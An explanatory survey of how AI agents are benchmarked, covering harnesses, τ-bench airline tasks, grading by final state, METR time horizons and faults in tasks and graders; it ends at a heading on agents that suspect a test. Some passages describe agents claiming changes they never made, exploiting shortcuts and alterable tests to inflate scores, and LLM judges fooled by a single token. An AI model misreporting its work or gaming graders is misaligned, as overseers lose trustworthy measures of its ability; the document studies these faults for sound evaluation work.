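# Evaluating AI agents: system-level benchmarks, tests of planning, and the diagnosis of failures

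## What is measured when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it act. The model itself takes in text and returns text, which the harness turns into action. The harness builds the model's input, offers tools such as a database query or a web browser, runs the tools that the model calls, handles errors and stops the run. Claude Code and Codex, two products for writing software, are harnesses. People test agents by giving them tasks and checking the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

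A model needs a harness to act, so a score on an agent benchmark measures both. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines an agent as the pair of a model and a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) connects the same definition to one that predates language models, in which an agent is any system that perceives an environment, acts on it to reach a goal and adjusts to the results. This excludes a single call to a model, as well as a script that runs the same way whatever the environment returns.

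Testing a model alone is simpler than testing an agent. The tester sends a prompt and compares the response with a stored answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, works this way. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, liken testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing a whole car under various driving conditions. A poor result for the whole agent may not show which component was at fault.

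### A customer who wants another flight

Suppose an airline customer wants to move from a Tuesday flight to a Wednesday one. A one-question test could cover whether a customer with a basic economy ticket may change flights. The stored answer is no, and the model gets it right or wrong. An agent must also find out which ticket this customer holds, and then act on the rule.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service errands. The database for its simulated airline holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach the database only through tools, six of which change records. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same arrangement of tools, database, policy and simulated customer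 in several recent tests of customer-service agents.

In a good run under the τ-bench policy, the agent might first ask for the customer's user ID and reservation number. It then queries the database, which returns the route, the cabin class and the passengers. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but this ticket is ordinary economy, so the agent searches Wednesday's flights. It describes the change, asks how the customer wants to pay any difference, and asks for an explicit yes, which the policy requires before any update to the database. Once the customer says yes, the agent calls the tool that updates the reservation and then writes, "Your flight is changed."

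The parts of this errand have standard names. Most of the definitions below follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Term | Meaning | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, which returns text or proposes a tool call | Proposes each reply to the customer and each database call |
| Harness | The software that lets the model act over many steps | Puts the policy and conversation before the model and passes its calls to the tools |
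| Evaluation harness | Separate software that sets up tasks, starts and records trials, grades them and adds up scores | Loads a fresh database, starts the simulated customer and computes the result |
| Task | One test case: a starting state, an instruction and a criterion of success | This customer, this reservation, this request and the correct final records |
| Trial | One attempt by an agent at one task | One whole conversation, from greeting to goodbye |
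| Step | One action by the agent and what came back from it | The reservation query and the record that the database returned |
| Transcript | The full record of a trial | Every message, tool call and result, with any visible reasoning |
| Outcome | The state of the environment when the trial ends | What the reservation table now contains |
| Grader | The code, model or person that judges an outcome or transcript | A program that compares the final database with the correct one |

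Many papers call the agent's harness a "scaffold" and the transcript a "trace", "trajectory" or "log". The two kinds of harness are easy to confuse. An airline that deployed this agent would need the agent's harness but not the evaluation harness.

### The loop

From the customer's first message to the last, one cycle repeats. The harness builds the context, which is the text and other input that the model gets at this step, from the state of the run so far. The model picks an action. The environment answers, and the harness updates the state. Wang and colleagues write one turn of the cycle as three expressions. In slightly simplified notation, the first gives the context,

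$$c_t = C_h(s_t),$$

the second gives the model's action,

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(c_t),$$

and the third gives the next state together with the result of the action:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t).$$

The state $s_t$ at step $t$ consists of the history, any files or plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. The harness's procedure $C_h$ turns that state into the context $c_t$. The model $m$ then assigns a probability to each possible response, and the action $a_t$ is drawn from the resulting distribution $\pi_m(c_t)$ (the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from"). Because every action is drawn at random, two trials of the same task can go differently. $U_h$ carries out the action, collects the result $o_t$ and produces the next state. $T_h$ checks the state before each turn and ends the run when its stopping condition holds.

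The model appears in only one of the three expressions. It learns about this customer only through $C_h$ and changes the database only through $U_h$. If the harness cuts the policy from the context to save space, even an excellent model will have to guess the rule on basic economy. The model and the harness are less separate than the notation implies, because $U_h$ may itself call the model, for example to summarize a long history.

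*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundaries slightly differently. It places the environment and the criterion of success outside the harness, and distinguishes what the model proposes from what the harness executes. One model response can lead to no action or to several. If the model sends a malformed request to update a flight and the harness rejects it, the attempt appears in the transcript but the database doesn't change. Counting proposed calls as actions would therefore count an update that never happened.

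### How errors carry forward

Each turn starts from the state the last one left, so a mistake in one step can affect later steps. Suppose the database returns "basic economy" and the model misreads this as ordinary economy. The agent tells the customer that the ticket allows changes, and the harness includes that statement in the history it gives the model at later steps. The agent then searches for flights, quotes the price and asks the customer to confirm, all correctly. The update goes through even though basic economy tickets can't be changed, because τ-bench's airline tools do not check this rule and the policy leaves the check to the agent.

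An agent's mistakes can also persist in the environment. Yao and colleagues describe a trial from their simulated shop in which a customer wanted to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat from one order. The policy allows one exchange per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first. The agent, running on GPT-4o, exchanged one item straight away. That call was valid, but it changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Because the exchange tool accepts only delivered orders, the agent could no longer exchange the other item.

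Longer tasks carry more risk of failure. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 20 steps without an error in about 67% of trials. Real agents can do better than this, because they can read an error message and recover, or worse, because one misreading can make later errors more likely. Anthropic writes that mistakes can "propagate and compound". *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in systems where several agents work together. An invented fact or a misdirected message causes further failures in later rounds, until the original cause is hard to identify.

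### What the agent reports and what the database holds

When an agent writes "Your flight is changed," that is a claim in the transcript, while the outcome is whatever the reservation table contains. Anthropic explains this distinction with almost the same example, in which an agent reports a booking that may or may not be in the database.

An agent can tell a customer that a flight has been changed when the requested change was not made. The update tool may have returned an error that the model overlooked, or the agent may have written the message without calling the tool. The agent may also have called the tool with the wrong date, which changed the record to a flight the customer never asked for. A grader that read only the closing message would pass all of these trials.

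Yao and colleagues therefore grade the database. Each task comes with the updates that a correct agent would make, and the evaluation harness compares the final database with the one that those updates produce. A second check looks in the agent's messages for any information that the customer needed, such as a refund amount. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the score is their product,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

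so a trial passes only if both checks do. The agent may ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it likes. The method depends on careful task writing, because the customer's wishes and the policy together must permit only one correct final state. That state can be an unchanged record. If the customer holds a basic economy ticket and will accept nothing but a flight change, the correct agent declines, and the grader expects the reservation to look as it did at the start.

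However, an agent can reach the correct outcome while breaking the policy. For example, it might move the right reservation to the right flight without first asking the user to confirm. The trial would still pass because the database matches, and the omission would appear only in the transcript. Yao and colleagues describe their own score as perhaps necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation.

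How a run ended is also separate from whether the agent succeeded. Zhang and colleagues count a run as a valid completion if it terminates normally and leaves something the grader can read, whether or not it is correct. An agent asked to update a reservation might end the conversation normally without changing anything, which is a valid completion but fails the task. Another might update the reservation correctly and then repeat itself until it hits the step limit. That run ended abnormally, but a grader that checks only the database would pass it.

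### From exam questions to errands

By the early 2020s the strongest models were nearing the maximum score on many exam-style benchmarks, and in 2023 researchers published several tests that required more than an answer. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Tasks were graded by result, so if the task was to place an order, the grader checked for the order. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive environments, from a Linux terminal to a card game, and recorded how runs ended, for instance with a badly formatted reply, an invalid action or an exhausted turn limit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real software problems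 from GitHub and graded each repair by running the project's own tests. The best model solved 1.96% of them. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of 466 questions with short answers that take several steps to reach, such as the enrollment figure of a particular clinical trial. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly.

The border between the two kinds of test was blurry. GAIA's grader compares two short strings, much as an exam does, but the agent has to work through the task to produce its answer. SWE-bench had realistic tasks but, at first, no agents. Jimenez and colleagues selected files from each codebase by keyword search, put them in the prompt and took a single patch from the model. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, say that models in this set-up behave more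 like "semi-agents". Harnesses that gave the model a terminal and let it search and edit files came later. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark, Anthropic reports that scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year.

### What a score leaves open

What can we infer from a figure like that about the model, the harness or any other single part of the system? And when a trial fails, how can we find out why?

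The airline tasks show how hard it can be to attribute a score to one part of an agent. In Yao and colleagues' own 2024 test, GPT-4o solved 35.2% of them. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on these tasks in one general-purpose harness, GPT-5 solved 30.0%. Few people would conclude that GPT-5 is the weaker model. The harnesses differed, but other conditions may have too, so these results do not establish that the harness caused the gap. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks cannot be used to compare models unless testers disclose the harness.

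Suppose the trial ends and the customer is still on the Tuesday flight. The model may have misapplied the policy, the harness may have dropped the customer's request from the context, the tool may have failed, or the simulated customer may have given the wrong date. The agent may also have been right to refuse, and the task's stored answer may be wrong. Each of these lowers the pass rate, the share of trials that succeed, by the same amount. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed trials from their simulated shop and traced 36 to the agent. The other four came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions they had written for the simulated customer.

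## How benchmarks set tasks and grade the outcome

To turn an errand like the flight change into a test, developers need a starting state, tools for the agent, an instruction, a grader and an environment that they can reset. Without a reset, a reservation that an agent canceled in one trial would be missing from the next. Many developers add a reference solution, a finished piece of work that the grader should pass. Anthropic recommends one for every task, to prove that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts the solution. The company considers a task good if two experts, judging separately, would agree on whether an attempt had passed.

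Grading with code is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but code may reject a valid result that takes an unexpected form. A language model can grade open-ended work, but its verdicts vary, and developers have to check them against those of human experts, who are slow and expensive.

Early tests of tool use often graded the calls, such as whether the model chose a valid function and filled in its arguments correctly. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* how later benchmarks moved to judging whether the whole task succeeded. This lets the agent take any route that works. How a benchmark checks for success depends on the kind of result the agent leaves.

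### Hidden tests for software

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench that human reviewers screened. Each task starts from a GitHub issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The agent edits the code, and the evaluation harness then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The edits must make the tests that failed on the original code pass, without breaking the tests that already passed.

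Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own tests. One task is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's version and passes it if the time is below a threshold.

A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only the behavior their writers thought to check. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) looked at the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 1, 2026. A stricter set of tests written by another group rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. Even good tests give little information about whether the code is easy to read or maintain, so Anthropic suggests adding automatic style and security checks or a language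 model's review.

### Final records and simulated customers

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, grades the final database in the same way. It keeps the airline and shop errands and adds phone-support tasks in which the simulated customer has tools too. The agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on the phone.

Comparing records works only if the stored answer is the best one. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 describes a τ²-bench flight task that the model "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better solution than the expected one. The customer held a basic economy ticket, so the correct response was supposed to be a refusal. The model instead upgraded the cabin first, which the policy permits, and then changed the flights. A real airline might welcome the paid upgrade, or it might see an evasion of its own rule.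 The grader marks the solution as a failure in either case because it accepts only one final state.

Checking only the final state also misses anything the agent did and then undid. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents, used a second scoring program to check its first. In one run, the agent changed a protected item and changed it back in the next step. The task's rules counted any change as a violation, but the second program missed it because it compared only the final state. Detecting this kind of violation requires a log of events as well as the final records.

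### Desktops and short answers

OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer, which it sees through screenshots and operates with mouse clicks and keystrokes. When the run ends, a script checks whatever the task should have changed, such as a file, an application's settings, the contents of a database or an element on the screen. According to Dong and colleagues, OSWorld's developers reported spending twice as much effort per task on the evaluation script as on the task itself. The scripts can also be too strict, and one audit judged about one in six runs marked as failures to be correct.

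GAIA avoids most of this because its grader only has to match a short answer. This is about as easy and objective as grading gets, but it doesn't assess how the agent reached its answer, so an agent could pass by guessing the right number or fail by misreading a digit after excellent research. Much office work also can't be graded this way because it doesn't end in a short answer.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

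For a research report or a redesigned piece of software, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model (an LLM judge) checks one by one. The simplest score is the share of criteria that pass. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) gives the rule for a benchmark called Finance-Agent:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, and $p_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ passes and 0 otherwise. Some criteria describe a correct statement and pass if the judge finds it in the answer. Others describe a contradiction and pass if the judge does not find it. An answer that satisfies six of eight criteria scores 0.75.

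Some judges run the agent's work as well as reading it. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the judge is the model GPT-6 Sol, running in the harness Codex. It reads the transcript, runs the code and can open the finished application in a browser. It marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence. The evaluation harness copies in the rubric only after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't read it. The judge isn't told how serious each criterion is. The developers weight the criteria by seriousness afterwards, and can change the weights without grading the runs again.

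An LLM judge can be accurate about everything it reads and still pass a bad result. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, combines a simulated user with an LLM judge and program checks. Two experts reviewed 60 failed sessions and attributed 53 of the failures to the agent and only seven to the test itself (three to the simulated user and four to the evaluator). However, some faults in the delivered work did not appear in the conversation or the report that the judge read, and only the program checks caught them. LLM judges can also be manipulated. Dong and colleagues, who would exclude them from scoring altogether, cite work in which a single token (a word or piece of a word) fooled one.

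### Generated tasks in E-Bench

Writing tasks and answers by hand limits how many a benchmark can have. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work for *E-Bench*, a benchmark that the Chinese company Tencent published in July 2026. It has 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: the game *Honor of Kings*, the music service QQ Music and the conferencing service Tencent Meeting.

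The developers first built a database for each product. They mapped which tables depend on others; for example, a song needs an album, and an album needs an artist. A language model then filled each table after the ones it depends on, and the database rejected any record that referred to one that didn't exist. Scripts repaired inconsistent dates, counts and statuses. The three databases together hold 76,317 rows in 41 tables. All tasks for a product share its database, so the agent has the full product's data to search, not just the few records its task requires.

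Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks using code and direct access to a temporary copy of the database. For each task, it inspected the data, made a change, and then wrote a request that would call for that change. The difference between the database before and after the change became the correct answer. The request gives a rule without listing the records that satisfy it. For example, it might refer to the unavailable songs in a user's favorites without naming them. The agent being tested has only the product's 25 to 33 ordinary tools and has to find every such song before acting. An agent that read only the first page of a long list would probably fail.

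Three models, including Opus 4.7 again, then attempted each task with full access to the data. The developers kept a task if at least two of them reproduced the recorded change, and dropped tasks that a weak model solved easily.

Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the database and passes only if the final changes exactly match the expected ones. A task requires changing 24.9 rows on average and 221 at most. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 models in one shared harness, with three trials per task. Kimi-K3 had the highest average pass rate over the three trials, at 73.79%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 72.03%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 68.78% and Grok 4.5 at 66.10%. No other model exceeded 53%. Kimi-K3 passed all three trials on only 58.82% of the tasks.

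The number of changes a task requires does not explain which tasks were hardest. *Honor of Kings* tasks need the fewest changes, 9.5 on average, but the models' mean score on them was 43.64%, compared with 58.87% on Tencent Meeting tasks, which average 48.5 changes. Part of the difficulty came from making long series of tool calls without a program. In a second version of the test, the agents could write Python programs that called the same tools, with everything else unchanged. All 11 models improved, Opus 4.8 took the lead with 81.11%, and the average number of tool calls per task fell from about 60 to 16.

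The three models that validated the answers could query the database directly, so their agreement doesn't show that an agent with ordinary tools can find the same information. Kimi-K3 solved 87.62% of the tasks at least once, which shows that such an agent can find it for most of them. Outsiders can't examine the rest because Tencent keeps the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them.

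### Pass, fail or something between

An agent that made 220 of 221 required changes would score zero on E-Bench, the same as an agent that did nothing. That may still be the right standard for someone's live account.

Graded credit distinguishes between results that would get the same grade under a pass-or-fail system. *FrontierVideo* (2026), which tests coding agents on video production, scores each criterion from 0 to 100. If a title has to sit at an exact position and credit falls to zero at 24 pixels away, a title 12 pixels off earns 50 points. The task score is a weighted average of its criteria, and a missing element counts against the agent. This score is harder to interpret than a pass or a fail, because a video with every title slightly out of place could score the same as one with half its titles missing, even though a client might accept only the video with the misplaced titles.

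### Task length as a score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, converts passes and failures into human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length. One way to write such a curve is

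$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in human time and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is always shorter.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

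By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

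*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), METR's latest update, presents new evaluations of public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For instance, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

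The exact horizons depend heavily on the human completion times used to calculate them. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in those times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend therefore seems more reliable than any one model's horizon.

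The same proportional increase in task length may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Difficulty increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

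### When the leading agents tie

Dong and colleagues rescored released runs from eight benchmarks to find out why scores stop distinguishing between the best agents. They found two problems with pass-or-fail grading, each of which needs a different remedy.

A single pass or fail per task carries little information, so small differences between agents are hard to distinguish from chance. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and neighbors in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart and never more than 1.4. The errors in the tests are larger than these gaps. The share of passing patches that the stricter tests rejected ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across the 30 agents, and even after allowing for chance it varied by about two points. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 out of 18 neighboring pairs, but removing the same share of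 passes at random reversed about as many. The order of agents this close together is therefore not meaningful, but larger differences are, since the benchmark can usually detect a gap of about six points.

A pass mark also gives no credit for exceeding it. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, and its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers, each containing models whose results are statistically indistinguishable. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs by whether they reached the level of the median human contestant, and all ten models tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant, by widely varying margins. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level split the newer models into two tiers, but it gave 89% of the older models zero on every task.

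They propose a score with room above the reference. Let $J$ be the quantity that matters in a task, such as a speedup. $J_{\text{base}}$ is its value for a simple baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ its value for a strong reference solution. $G$ is 1 if the result passes a strict validity check and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right).$$

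Suppose the reference makes a program four times as fast as the baseline. An agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. The cap at 3 keeps one extreme result from dominating the average. The logarithm follows from two requirements. A score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it must be a function $f$ of the ratio to the baseline. Successive improvements should also add up, so that doubling the speed twice scores twice as much as doubling it once. This means $f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$, and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm.

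On ALE-Bench, the new score restored the three tiers. Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three of which tied when graded pass or fail. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

Such a score needs a quantity to measure, but a task such as changing a flight is either done or not. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such task in their samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. Ranking agents more finely on errands and bug fixes would require better graders and more tasks or trials.

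### Which benchmarks still separate agents

The table shows how many tiers Dong and colleagues found among the top ten systems on each benchmark. More tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Work | Tiers, usual score | Tiers, proposed graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 1 | Not tested |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 1 | Not tested on the leaderboard |
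| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop | 2 (seven agents with data) | Not tested |
| AlgoTune | Speeding up numerical programs | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Speeding up real software projects | 1 (seven models) | 4 |
| ALE-Bench | Optimization contests | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Software and research tasks | 3 | Not possible with the released data |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 4 | 3 |

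The comparison is rough because each benchmark has results for a different set of models. MLE-bench separates its top ten most finely even though it grades only pass or fail, so graded credit isn't always an improvement. SWE-bench Verified is now rarely used to compare the newest models. The last flagship model announcement to report a score on it dates from April 2026.

Terminal-Bench scores need a version number because the benchmark is changing. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* describes a corrected version, 2.1, on which scores rose by up to 12 points while the ranking stayed nearly the same. In *Continuous Benchmarks*, Terminal-Bench's developers now favor updating the benchmark frequently and regrading or rerunning old trials where necessary. Cost can distinguish agents that tie on tasks passed. Among four of the tied leaders on version 2.0, the median cost of a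 run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

E-Bench separates strong systems from weaker ones, but it probably can't separate its top two, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5. With 323 tasks, chance in the choice of tasks could move a score near 74% by about two points, which is more than the gap between those two systems. The drop of almost 14 points from fourth place to fifth is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks.

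The best systems can still fall short on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

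## Faults in the tasks, graders and records

A pass shows that an agent has an ability only if two conditions hold, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the task was done. Together they form a chain:

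$$\text{the agent has the ability} \iff \text{it completes the task} \iff \text{the grader passes the trial}$$

Faults in a task or its grader can make an agent seem more or less able than it is. An agent without the ability being tested can complete the task if the answer sits in a file it can open, while no agent can complete a task that depends on a customer reservation missing from the database. Incomplete software tests pass wrong patches, and an overly strict text match fails right answers. Even when the task is sound, an able agent can still fail a trial by chance.

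Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won conference awards. They drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 from these and from earlier reports of faults. According to its items on tasks, developers should clear away anything left from the previous task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and write a program that solves the task. The items on outcomes depend on the grading method. Developers who grade by matching text should make sure that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer, and those who grade by comparing records should also check for changes the task didn't call for. The last items cover reporting, including how much known flaws affect the scores.

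They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, OSWorld and WebArena. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some of the faults were large:

- In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the original one. An agent that does nothing passes all of them, which beats the 35.2% that GPT-4o scored on the whole set.
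- SWE-Lancer, a test of software work, left its own tests where the agent could alter them. An agent could have scored 100% without solving anything.
- KernelBench, which tests programs written for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to each program but not their arrangement. It overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.
- OSWorld relied on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

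The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what the graders would allow, whether or not any agent on a leaderboard did it. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from real agents' work.

### The airline tasks

According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or specification. A companion *Benchmark* page covers the remaining 26 and describes what was wrong with the others. Some answer keys list the wrong passenger details. Others expect the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it, and a few tasks depend on dates that have already passed. The best of 13 agents solved 58.8% of the full set and 83.1% of the remaining 26.

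In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the transcripts and flagged 35 and 33 tasks. The researchers checked each task by hand and cleared roughly three in ten of those the models had flagged. They found faults in 25 tasks: nine answers that contradicted the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight errors in the database, the tools or the grading. A team at Amazon had earlier flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among these 25.

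When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would solve a task in all five trials rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies a figure of about 1.6% on the faulty half, so almost no agent could solve those tasks reliably. Part of the rise is due to selection, because the search for faults began with tasks that agents had failed, but the researchers identified a specific error in each task they removed. The original set of 50 tasks therefore understated the reliability of capable agents, while also giving too much credit to an agent that did nothing.

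τ²-bench has wrong answers too. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a customer asks to cancel two reservations and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. The grader looks for "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. It fails the trial, although the final database is exactly right.

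### Tools that report a change they did not make

Grading by final records also assumes that the tools work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested this in September by treating each tool's description as a contract. A person, or sometimes a language model, turns each statement in the description into a condition that a program can check. The program then starts a fresh environment, saves its state, calls the tool, saves the state again and compares the two states. The tool should reject some of these calls.

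Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects among 34 tools that change records in four benchmarks. One τ²-bench tool, for example, adds mobile data to a phone line, and its description says that the line must be active. When called on a suspended line, the tool still added 40 GB and billed the customer $80, because someone had disabled the code that checks the line's status.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When the agent asks to change a record, it receives a message that its request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. MedAgentBench's developers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it, and the grader uses the message as its evidence. A pass on these tasks therefore means that the agent sent the right request, which is useful to know. However, an agent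 that checked the record afterwards would find its change missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless only if the agent's own instructions or tools disclose it.

It is less clear how much such defects distort published scores. None of τ²-bench's reference solutions triggers either of the two defects found there, so Bellibatlu and colleagues had to construct 1,120 artificial runs to show that the grader would reward adding data to a suspended line and would fail a repaired tool. Their program also missed most of the defects they planted to test it, so there are probably more than seven real ones.

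### Scores without the intended ability

Even with sound tools and a correct answer key, an agent may reach the answer by a route that the developers did not intend. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July, call a benchmark's protocol valid only if success still requires the intended ability. To show that a score is misleading, they require evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. An exposed file that the agent never opens does not count. Where they have a score for the same task without the shortcut, they measure the inflation as

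$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

An LLM judge looked for this chain of evidence in 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks, and had to cite the exact record for each link. It found shortcuts that were both exposed and used in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks and 67.0% of Frontier Science transcripts. In the comparisons that Shao and colleagues could make, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score. Only some runs allow a comparison, so this range is not the average score inflation for any benchmark.

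In one AutoLab task, the agent has to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a well-known published design, with no sign that it had searched for one itself, and received full marks. The score doesn't show whether the agent could discover an unpublished design, which was the point of the task, though the submission would satisfy someone who only needed the network. Kirgis and colleagues respond similarly to the argument that "a win is a win". They say a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut may not be available.

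In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 84 recorded passes on professional tasks. They reran the grader on the saved work, traced where the answers came from, compared the agent's final claim with the outcome and repeated each task five times. Only 19 passes met all four checks. The other 65 are not all false passes, because a pass was also rejected if the grader could not run offline or if the repeated results varied.

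### Agents that suspect a test

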